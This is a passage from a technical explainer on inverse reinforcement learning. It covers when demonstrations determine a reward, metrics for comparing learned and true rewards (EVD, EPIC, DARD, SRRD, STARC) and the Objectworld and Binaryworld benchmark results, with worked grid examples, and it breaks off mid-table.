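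In the four-cell grid, the agent in A can reach A, B and C, and the agent in B can reach A, B and D, so all four cells are linked. If the agent could not stay put, it would alternate between one of A and D and one of B and C. Adding 5 to the rewards of both A and D would then raise every return from a given cell by the same amount, so no demonstration could reveal the change.

Wulfmeier and colleagues' reward networks take only state features as input, so the rewards they learn are state-only. On a large grid with known transitions, where the agent can stay or move to any neighbouring cell, all the cells are linked. Unlimited soft-optimal demonstrations would therefore determine a state-only reward up to a constant, even one as irregular as the four-of-nine rule. The true reward may not be state-only, for instance if moving uses fuel and staying doesn't. An observer can sometimes detect this,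 because Cao and colleagues show that many policies fit no state-only reward. The demonstrator also has to be soft-optimal, because an optimal one would behave the same way under both penalties for mud, even though both rewards are state-only.

A deadline can help determine the reward even when the reward depends on the action. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies soft-optimal demonstrators that act for a fixed number of steps under a reward that stays the same throughout. The proof that shaping leaves behavior unchanged needed the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) to vanish. With a deadline after n steps, it generally doesn't, so a shaped reward would make the demonstrator try to finish where Φ is high, and an observer would notice. On the last step, the demonstrator's action probabilities depend only on immediate rewards and any reward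 given at the end. At each earlier step, they also depend on the rewards from one more future step.

Cao and colleagues generalise this result. They assume that moves always succeed, the observer knows the final payment, and the agent can stay in the start state and reach every other state within d steps. Any deadline of at least d + 1 steps is then enough to determine the reward up to a constant. From A in the four-cell grid, d is 2, so three steps would be enough for all 12 numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume a fixed number of steps, but they allow a different reward at each step. Φ can then also change from step to step and be zero at the end, so the reward is ambiguous again.

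Without a deadline, an observer can watch demonstrators with the same reward in two environments that differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors. A change to the reward stays hidden only if it amounts to shaping in both. For such a change there must be functions w and w̃ with

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. If this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant, Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing, and prove that two soft-optimal policies then determine the reward up to a constant. In the four-cell grid any two different discount factors satisfy the condition. If the agent can't stay put, no two discount factors do, because adding 5 to A and D has no effect under either.

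Two nearly identical environments may satisfy the condition and still be of little use. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer has to solve a system of linear equations, and if that system is close to having several solutions, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

An observer needs more environments if the demonstrators are optimal. Cao and colleagues report Amin and Singh's proof that observing optimal demonstrators in several suitably chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to a constant and a positive scale. For example, in the grid with cell B walled off, an optimal agent in A crosses the mud only if the penalty is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9, 4 for γ = 0.8 and 0.67 for γ = 0.4. If the true penalty is 1, the agent crosses in the first two cases but not in the third. An observer who knows the other rewards can conclude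 that the penalty is between 0.67 and 4, and could narrow the range by using more discount factors.

The observer can also restrict which rewards to consider. For linear rewards and a soft-optimal demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two lists of weights give the same behaviour exactly when their rewards differ by a shaping term wherever the demonstrator goes. So the data determine the weights if no combination of features, except the one with all weights zero, is a shaping term there. The four-cell grid meets this condition with one feature for mud and one for the goal. If the designer adds a feature that equals 1 everywhere, its weight could be anything, because a constant reward is a form of shaping.

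This test is for linear rewards with fixed features, so it doesn't cover networks that learn their own features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave more general reward classes to future work.

### What a flexible network can't decide

A linear reward with a few features avoids much of the ambiguity because it can't represent most of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. This only helps if it can represent the true reward, and with raw colours as features it can't represent the four-of-nine rule. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the true reward, but it can also represent more of the false ones that fit. If its input contains the action or the next state, it may be able to represent many shaped versions of the true reward.

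All these versions of the reward predict the demonstrated visits exactly, so the training signal is zero for each of them. The version the network learns therefore depends on its starting weights, its architecture and any penalty in the training objective. Making the network more flexible doesn't remove this ambiguity.

A penalty picks out one reward, but it may not be the true one. Suppose an observer of the four-state line looks for the three forward rewards with the smallest sum of squares that keep the return from state 0 at 0.81. These are about 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27, with a sum of squares of 0.27. The true rewards are 0, 0 and 1, with a sum of squares of 1, so the penalty has spread over all three steps a reward that the demonstrator receives only on arrival. A potential of about (0, 0.36, 0.73, 0) turns the true rewards into the smaller ones.

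### When equivalent rewards stop being equivalent

For imitation in the original environment, it doesn't matter which of the equivalent rewards is recovered. Any reward that differs from the true one only by shaping and S′-redistribution ranks all policies correctly there, so an agent that maximises it does as well as one that has the true reward. Skalse and Abate accept that imitation doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's real motives. But learning what a person values, or using the reward in a different environment, requires more than an equivalent reward.

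Shaping alone does not change which policies are optimal, even when the transitions change. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that this holds for every MDP with the same discount factor. However, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) must be recomputed using the state s′ that the agent actually reaches, and a learned reward may not do that.

Suppose a network has learned the shaped rewards in the table as a function of the state and the action, and someone then installs a one-way door between states 1 and 2, so that an agent trying to move back from 2 stays in 2. The network still gives 9.5 for the attempt, because in training that action led to state 1. The agent can collect 9.5/(1 − 0.9) = 95 by pushing against the door forever, but only 6 by moving forward to the goal, so it never reaches the goal. If the reward depended on the state where the agent lands, each failed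 attempt would give 0.5, for a total of 5, and the agent would go forward.

Giving the network the next state as an input doesn't guarantee the better outcome. In the original environment, trying to move back from 2 never left anyone in 2, so the demonstrations give no information about the reward for that transition. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the transitions change at all, even in one state, some rewards that fit the original demonstrations have the wrong optimal policies in the new environment.

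A new discount factor causes trouble even for a reward that depends on where the agent lands. If an agent with γ = 0.88 uses a reward shaped for 0.9, the added term is

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.88Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.02Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless shaping for the new agent, but the rest is a real bonus for entering states with a high Φ. In the four-state line, each step spent in state 1 earns a bonus of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Ignoring the bracketed part, staying there forever is worth 0.1/0.12 = 0.83 and moving on to the goal is worth −0.1 + 0.88 = 0.78, so the agent stays in state 1. With a larger Φ, an even smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that any change, however small, can have this effect, provided the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes.

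These worst-case theorems show that some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations will fail after a change, but not that training usually picks one of those. They also allow rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state in any way. If the true reward depends only on the state and all the states are linked, a soft-optimal demonstrator's behavior determines the reward up to a constant added to every state's reward. In a task that never ends, this constant doesn't affect which policy is best, whatever the transitions or the discount factor.

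## How is a learned reward compared with the true one?

In a constructed test, an experimenter chooses a true reward, generates demonstrations from it and hides it from the method. Comparing the learned reward with the true one is difficult because two rewards can differ at every transition and still lead to the same behaviour. Some tests compare the reward values directly, some compare the policies that the rewards lead to, and others compare the values after removing differences that don't affect behaviour, such as shaping.

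### Correlating reward values

The test that needs the least computation is the Pearson correlation ρ, the covariance of the two rewards over some set of states or transitions, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It takes one evaluation of each reward per transition and no policy. Unlike a plain distance between the two lists of values, it also ignores differences in scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart by such a distance even though they rank all policies identically. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

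Shaping, however, can ruin the correlation. These are the five moves between neighbouring states on the four-state line, with the true reward and the shaped version from the previous section:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | −9.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 9.5 |

The averages are 0.2 and 1.1. Multiplying each pair of deviations from these averages and adding up gives 4.9, and the squared deviations add up to 0.8 and 255.7. So

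ρ = 4.9 / √(0.8 × 255.7) ≈ 0.34,

although an agent behaves identically under the two rewards.

The correlation can also overstate how good a learned reward is. In the four-cell grid, suppose a method learns a penalty of 10 for mud instead of 1 and gets the other cells right. Over the four cells, the learned rewards (0, 0, −10, 1) have a correlation of 0.87 with the true ones (0, 0, −1, 1). But if a wall blocked cell B, an agent with the learned reward would not cross the mud and would never reach the goal.

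A low correlation is stronger evidence of a real error when both rewards depend only on the state and all the states are linked, because shaping can then only add a constant, which doesn't affect ρ. It still doesn't show how much the error would reduce the true reward an agent earns.

### Expected value difference

The expected value difference (EVD) measures that cost. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π under the true reward, averaged over the start states. If π\* is an optimal policy for the true reward and π_L is an optimal policy for the learned one, then

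EVD = J(π\*) − J(π_L).

EVD uses the learned reward only to choose π_L and scores policies with the true reward, so it measures the regret of an agent that optimizes the learned reward. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EVD because it can compare methods whose rewards have different functional forms, such as a weighted sum and a network. On the four-state line, the shaped reward and the true one have the same optimal policy, so the EVD is 0.

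On a small grid, computing the expected value difference (EVD) requires running value iteration once on the learned reward and once on the true one, then evaluating the resulting policies. The EVD is in units of the true reward, so a value of 3 may be large or small depending on the range of returns in the task. It can also depend on how the solver breaks ties. If the learned reward is 0 everywhere, for example, every policy is optimal under it, and the EVD depends on which one the solver picks.

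A more serious problem is that a wrong reward can have a low EVD, partly because few decisions may depend on the part that is wrong. Under the four-of-nine rule, about a quarter of the cells have a positive reward, and an agent that can stay put needs to reach only one of them. If the learned reward identifies a good cell near each starting point and doesn't overrate other cells, the agent loses little even if the reward is wrong about most of the map. An EVD near zero is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the rule.

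The EVD can also be 0 when the learned reward is wrong, if the error doesn't affect the optimal policy in the environment being tested. For example, a mud penalty of 10 instead of 1 doesn't change the optimal policy in the original grid, so the EVD there is 0 from every starting cell.

### Testing in a new environment

With cell B walled off, the same learned reward has an EVD of 7.2 from A, because the agent stays at A instead of crossing the mud. This is a reason to also compute the EVD in an environment where nobody gave demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) does this on the Objectworld benchmark by applying the learned reward to a new world with the same kinds of objects.

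*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an error that the first test misses. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

Two rewards for a three-by-three grid, called Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy when moves always succeed. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the best policy for Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cell with a penalty of 4. The two rewards would therefore look equivalent in a test without slipping.

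Each new environment needs its own planning run, and a good result applies only to the changes that the experimenter tested. Large tasks have no exact solver, so researchers train π_L with reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It can make a correct reward look wrong if the training algorithm never finds a good policy for it. It is also slow. They estimated that training the policies needed to compare five rewards on a simple simulated task would take over four hours.

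### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed removing any shaping from the rewards and then comparing them directly, without training a policy. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, takes three steps to compute.

1. For each state s, compute m(s), the average reward for a transition from s to a randomly chosen state under a randomly chosen action. Then replace the reward of every transition by

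C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄,

where m̄ is the average of m over all states.

2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution.

3. Report √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 when ρ = 1, about 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are opposite.

The first step works because shaping with a potential Φ lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant that is the same for every state. On the four-state line, the true rewards for going from state 1 to states 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so m(1) = 0.25. The shaped rewards are −5, −0.5, −9.5 and −4, so m(1) = −4.75, which is lower by exactly Φ(1) = 5. For state 2, m is 0.25 under the true reward and 5.25 under the shaped one. Leaving out the constant γm̄, the transformed reward for moving from 1 to 2 is

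true: 0 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.025

shaped: −9.5 + 0.9 × 5.25 + 4.75 = −0.025.

The other moves agree in the same way, so ρ = 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Without the first step, the correlation would have been 0.34 and the distance 0.57.

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler ways of allowing for shaping. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), correlates the total returns of whole episodes instead of single rewards. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every return from s₀, which distorts the correlation unless all episodes start in the same state. On the four-state line, the direct paths to the goal from states 0, 1 and 2 have true returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and shaped returns of 0.81, −4.1 and 6, so the correlation is only 0.54.

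The other baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward closest to the other. It then divides the remaining difference by the corresponding difference for a reward of zero. In large tasks, the search uses gradient descent on a neural network that represents Φ and may stop before finding the best match.

The comparison used a simulated point that accelerates left or right along a line and must reach the middle. For two equivalent rewards, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001, compared with 0.58 for NPEC and 0.56 for ERC. The paper says the NPEC results took 31 hours to compute, though a timing table in its appendix lists about 8 hours. EPIC took under two hours, and a rougher version of it took 17 seconds.

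They then tested whether a small EPIC distance predicts good behaviour in a simulated maze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards with regression on true reward values, with comparisons between pairs of paths, and with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network and a policy together. For each reward, they trained policies from scratch in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. They also designed a reward called Mirage to fool the measures. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

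| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of paths | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Returns closer to zero are better. The rewards with small distances led to good policies in both mazes, and those with large distances did not. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only a handful of rewards and one maze task. It is also weak evidence about adversarial IRL in general, because Gleave and colleagues were testing distances and ran that method close to its default settings.

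The theory behind EPIC includes an upper bound on regret. If R is the true reward and D is the EPIC distance, an agent that follows the optimal policy for the learned reward loses at most

16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward values. K is large enough that neither optimal policy, at any given time, makes any transition with probability greater than K times that transition's coverage probability. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, provided K is large enough for the policies optimal under them. The loss therefore goes to zero as D does, even in an untested environment.

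The guarantee is weak unless the distance is tiny. If all transitions in the four-cell grid are covered equally, K can be as high as 4² × 3 = 48, which makes the factor in front of ‖R‖₂D equal to 7,680. At a distance of 0.01, the bound on the loss is then more than 50, although no two policies in that grid differ in return by more than 20.

A large distance between the learned and true rewards, however, doesn't guarantee any loss. Gleave and colleagues note that if the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies earn the same, so optimizing the wrong reward does no harm.

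### Which transitions to compare

The Mirage reward shows that the distance can be misleadingly small when the transitions used to compute it cover too little of the environment. The distance of 0.40 in the table comes from transitions made by a mixture of an expert and a random policy. With transitions from the random policy alone, the distance was 0.017, less than that of any learned reward. With transitions from the expert alone, it was 0.00005, because the expert never goes near the remote spot. A new policy trained on Mirage fails because it does go there.

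Coverage mattered less for the learned rewards, whose EPIC distances changed by less than a factor of two and whose ranking did not change. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions.

Covering implausible transitions causes a different problem. To compute m(1) on the four-state line, EPIC needs the reward for a jump from state 1 to state 3, which no agent can make. A formula gives a value for this jump, but a network's training data contains no such transition. Suppose a network outputs the correct shaped reward for every possible move and 0 for every impossible jump. Its m(1) is then −3.75 instead of −4.75, and the averages for states 0 and 2 are also wrong. If all four states are equally likely in the averages and the five moves are equally likely in the correlation, ρ falls from 1 to 0.52 and the EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.49, even though the network would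 lead an agent to exactly the right behaviour.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, identified this problem and proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It replaces the first step of EPIC with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

A is a random action, S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Choosing these states requires a transition model, which may itself be learned. In experiments with a simulated navigation task and a simulated robot arm, DARD predicted better than EPIC how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform.

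The formula still includes some impossible transitions, because its last term pairs a state reachable from s with a state reachable from s′, and the agent may be unable to go directly from one to the other. For the move from 1 to 2 on the line, it includes a jump from 0 to 3. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such jumps are at least close to real transitions, and found that the rewards they tested were not very sensitive to them.

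Skalse and colleagues constructed a case in which the DARD distance between two rewards is positive even though the rewards differ only for impossible moves. The agent can only go around a cycle of three states, and both rewards are zero for every move it can make, so all policies are equally good under either reward.

Comparisons also become unreliable when the data contain too few of the possible transitions. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates the problem with eight states and a constant reward to which random shaping was added. EPIC's first step should give a chosen transition the same value in every trial, whatever the shaping. Over 1,000 trials, the standard deviation of that value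 was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. The usual EPIC estimate divides by the number of transitions that should be present, so a missing transition counts as a reward of zero.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over states that follow one another in the data. The first step becomes

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

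S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s, respectively, and S₅ and S₆ follow S₁ and S₂. S₃ is any state where a recorded transition starts, and S₄ follows S₃. The first four terms resemble those of EPIC and DARD but leave some shaping behind, which the other four cancel. The last two terms can still require transitions missing from the data, but the data usually contains some of what they require.

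Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error that remains when some transitions are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. They divide the error by the largest value the formula could produce, which grows with the number of terms. SRRD has eight terms and the other two have four, so part of SRRD's advantage comes from a larger denominator.

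The experiments are more persuasive. On 20 by 20 grids where the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the data covered less than 10% of the conceivable transitions. SRRD came much closer than EPIC or DARD to the correct distance of zero between equivalent rewards on these grids, and EPIC did little better than the raw correlation.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of paths, by comparing the rewards inferred from the paths. On a grid with rewards from maximum entropy IRL, the accuracy was 70.0% with SRRD, 68.9% with DARD, 57.5% with EPIC and 57.4% with the raw correlation. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. These results show that SRRD separates agents well. Most of the comparisons had no true reward, so they don't show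 that a reward at a small SRRD distance is close to the true one.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues asked which properties a distance between rewards should have, and defined a family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that have them. Each STARC distance first applies a linear transformation to each reward that removes shaping and S′-redistribution. It then divides each result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards.

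One suitable transformation, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), starts by choosing any fixed policy π and computing its value V(s) in each state under the reward being transformed. The new reward is the average over next states of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

On the four-state line, let π be the policy that always stays put. Under the true reward, staying is worth 0 everywhere, so the transformation changes nothing. Under the shaped reward, staying in state 1 earns −0.5 per step, which is worth −0.5/0.1 = −5, and staying in state 2 is worth 5. The shaped reward for moving from 1 to 2 becomes −9.5 + 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0, and the one for moving from 2 to 3 becomes 6 − 5 = 1. The rewards for all other moves become 0, so the transformation recovers the true reward and the STARC distance is 0. The calculation uses only moves the agent can make, so a network's output for impossible jumps doesn't affect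 it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. They also prove an upper and a lower bound on regret. Let d be the distance, and let the range be the difference between the highest and lowest true return that any policy can achieve. If an agent changes from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, its true return falls by at most

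U × range × d.

There is also always some such change that lowers the true return by at least

L × range × d.

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any two distances with both properties differ by at most constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues do not expect substantial improvements on STARC.

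STARC corrects two shortcomings of EPIC. Because EPIC does not remove S′-redistribution, it can give a positive distance between rewards that order all policies identically, so it has no lower bound on lost return. Its upper bound is proportional to the size of the reward values, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return. STARC's upper bound is relative to the range of returns, so it limits the share of the achievable return that an agent can lose. The bound also covers any change of policy that the learned reward favours, which matters because training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy.

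In the four-cell grid, staying in a cell forever is worth ten times its reward, so VAL with the policy of staying put gives 9(r(s′) − r(s)) for a move from s to s′. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the rewards with mud penalties of 1 and 10 are then 0.44 apart, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The STARC distance detects the error even when cell B isn't walled off, because crossing the mud is better than staying in A with a penalty of 1 but worse with a penalty of 10.

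| Measure | Shaped reward on the line | Mud penalty of 10 in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of raw values | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| EVD in the original environment | 0 | 0 |
| STARC distance there | 0 | 0.44 |
| EVD after a change | 0.81 with a one-way door | 7.2 with B walled off |

The last row for the line assumes that the network learned the shaped reward as a function of state and action, which makes the agent push against the door forever. The STARC distance of 0 doesn't rule this out, because the distance depends on the transitions, which the door changes. The distance is 1.33 when recomputed with the door in place. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment in which the reward will be used, but this requires an experimenter to know those transitions or be able to sample them.

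One experiment tested how well 223 measures of the difference between rewards correlated with regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks with 32 states and four actions. EPIC scored 0.778, DARD 0.782 and STARC with VAL 0.856. Replacing squared differences with absolute ones raised STARC's score to 0.873. How differences are calculated can affect the score more than the choice among these three measures. EPIC's first step combined with a comparison based on the largest single difference scored only 0.052.

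VAL is harder to compute in large tasks because it requires an estimate of V, which usually means training another network. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped version was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimates for a somewhat different reward, a random one and an opposite one were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but a single estimate is weak evidence of how good a reward is. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct distances were meant to avoid, so they left STARC out of their experiments.

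### Training a fresh policy

On a small grid, the EVD calculation finds the best policy for the finished reward. Many methods for larger tasks instead train a policy alongside the reward, and researchers often report how well that policy performs. The policy can perform well even when the final reward is bad, because it was trained on a reward that kept changing, and the final version only has to be accurate around the behaviour the policy has already settled into.

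The fresh-policy test trains a new policy from random starting weights on the frozen learned reward, then scores that policy with the true reward. In the maze experiment of Gleave and colleagues, the policies trained alongside the two adversarial IRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same frozen rewards, in the same maze, got −27.3 and −30.7. The new policies made different transitions from the original ones, and the learned rewards were apparently wrong on those transitions.

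*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies the test in detail. The rewards were learned from preference comparisons rather than demonstrations. A program with access to the true reward repeatedly compared two short stretches of behaviour and chose one with probability proportional to the exponential of that stretch's total reward. A network learned a reward from these choices, while a policy trained on that reward supplied new behaviour to compare.

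On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original policy trained between them, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. They learned ten rewards for each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. The comparisons in the longest runs came mostly from good running, so they suspect the network learned little about how to get from falling over to running. HalfCheetah's true reward is essentially linear, so a new policy can fail even when the true reward is simple.

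The cause is clearer in the other task, a 20 by 20 grid where a narrow gap joins an inner and an outer room and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely went outside, so the network had little information about the outer room and sometimes assigned very high rewards there by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues calculated the soft-optimal policy directly here, so the failures came from the learned rewards and not from poor training. Averaging the outputs of five networks reduced the accidental high rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

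These results don't show how often IRL rewards fail the test, since comparisons include bad behaviour, while demonstrations tend to concentrate on good behaviour from the start. This could make the problem worse for rewards learned from demonstrations, and the maze results are consistent with that.

The test requires a full training run for each new policy, and several runs are needed because results vary with the random starting weights. In a large task, a failure may come from the training algorithm, although training policies on the true reward with the same settings helps rule this out. A success shows that a policy can learn the task from the learned reward in one environment, but that policy may never visit some of the states where the reward is wrong.

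Measuring a reward distance can also give a different result from training new policies on the learned reward. In another grid, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after about 400,000 training steps, while new policies continued to do well. The learned reward's errors did not affect the decisions the task required.

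## Did networks recover non-linear rewards in the benchmark experiments?

In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues tested their reward network on two synthetic grids, Objectworld and Binaryworld, and it did clearly better than a linear reward on both. Their main measure was expected value difference (EVD), which measures how well an agent would do with the learned rewards, not how close those rewards are to the true ones. The strongest competitor, a Gaussian process, needed fewer demonstrations than the network on Objectworld but more on Binaryworld.

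### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues introduced Objectworld in 2011 to test their Gaussian process method. A program scatters objects over a grid, usually 32 by 32, and gives each object an outer and an inner colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of sending it in a random direction instead. The reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. The inner colours and any further outer colours are distractors that don't affect the reward.

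The features are the distances from a cell to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. Another version of the task uses yes-or-no features for whether each distance is less than 1, less than 2, and so on up to 32. A method receives 4 distances or 128 yes-or-no features when there are two inner and two outer colours, and 24 distances or 768 yes-or-no features when there are twelve of each. In each case, only two of the features matter.

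No weighted sum of these features can rank the cells correctly. Let a be the weight on being near colour 1 and b the weight on being near colour 2. To penalise cells near only colour 1, a must be negative. But then a cell near only colour 2 scores b, which is more than the a + b scored by a cell near both, so the agent prefers cells with zero reward to cells with positive reward. The other distance thresholds don't help, because the same argument applies to any function of one distance plus any function of the other.

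Even so, Objectworld is a milder test of non-linearity than the four-of-nine rule. If the rewards are 1, −1 and 0 and the grid holds 25 objects of each of the two colours, the best weighted sum explains about 57% of the variance in the reward, ignoring the edges of the grid, compared with 5.5% for four-of-nine.

Levine and colleagues sampled their demonstrations from a soft-optimal policy, so the demonstrator behaved exactly as their method assumed. They gave each method between 4 and 128 demonstrations of 8 steps each, then computed the EVD on the training grid and on four new random grids. They repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian process consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 decisions, and the grid has 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations, the Gaussian process maintained this performance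 as the number of colours rose to twelve. Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more data but still performed worse than the Gaussian process, and it did better with yes-or-no features than with raw distances.

The same paper's highway simulator experiment shows why it is important to test on new environments. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible, but within two car lengths of a police vehicle it kept to at most twice the speed of traffic, so the reward for speed depended on where the police were. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the road where it was trained, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had learned rewards that worked for the original traffic but depended on the wrong features.

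### The 2015 comparison

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the 32 by 32 grid and the reward rule but used only one set of colours. With two colours, the continuous version has two features and both affect the reward, so the main comparison on raw distances has no distractor features.

They also generated the demonstrations differently, using a demonstrator that followed the optimal policy but took random actions 30% of the time. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, the 30% randomness was part of the environment, so the demonstrator could plan for it. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the five, this demonstrator takes its best action 76% of the time and each of the others 6% of the time, however much reward the mistake loses. A soft-optimal demonstrator, by contrast, is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward.

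The mistakes therefore contain no information about the reward. Even unlimited demonstrations would show only which actions are best, so the size of the rewards would be as uncertain as if the demonstrator were optimal. The method can reduce this uncertainty only by requiring cells with the same features to have the same reward.

Binaryworld uses the four-of-nine rule and the nine colour features from the first section, so it has no distractors.

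For both benchmarks, the network had two hidden layers of rectified linear units. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained it with AdaGrad, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. They compared it with linear maximum entropy IRL, the Gaussian process, and Choi and Kim's method of learning logical conjunctions (labelled NPB-FIRL in the paper). They tested on both the training grids and new random ones. The paper presents the EVDs as curves, without a table of values.

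| Method | Objectworld | Binaryworld |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maximum entropy IRL | Could not capture the reward well | Worse than the network |
| Gaussian process | Good with few demonstrations | Needed many more demonstrations |
| NPB-FIRL | Not run; similar to the Gaussian process in Choi and Kim's tests | Surprisingly poor |
| Reward network | Matched the Gaussian process, given more demonstrations | Best |

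On Objectworld, the pattern was the same with continuous and yes-or-no features. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that the network's need for more data is unimportant for robots that collect data on their own, but this argument is weaker when a person has to give every demonstration.

### Why the Gaussian process needed less data on Objectworld

The Gaussian process's assumption that similar features mean similar rewards suits Objectworld, where a small change in distance leaves the reward the same unless it crosses a threshold. Levine and colleagues' version for continuous features can also learn where the thresholds are. Before comparing two distances, it passes each distance x through the function

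w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ))

and learns m and ℓ from the demonstrations. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 1 and 2 become 0.00 and 0.01, while distances of 4 and 10 become 0.99 and 1.00. The method then treats all distances well below 3 as nearly the same, and all those well above 3 as nearly the same, but allows a large difference in reward between the two groups. Objectworld's reward has exactly this form. The drawback is that the likelihood has several local peaks, and the method needed random restarts to find a good one consistently.

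A network starts without these assumptions, so it has to learn from the demonstrations that the reward is flat on either side of each threshold. This is a plausible reason it needed more demonstrations.

### Why the network did better on Binaryworld

Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that kernel functions typically generalise locally, and that neural networks are better at generalising non-locally when the function is highly irregular. Binaryworld is an extreme case. Take a block with four blue cells, which is worth 1, and compare it with the blocks that differ from it in a given number of cells:

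| Cells that differ | Kernel similarity | Average reward of these blocks |
|---|---|---|
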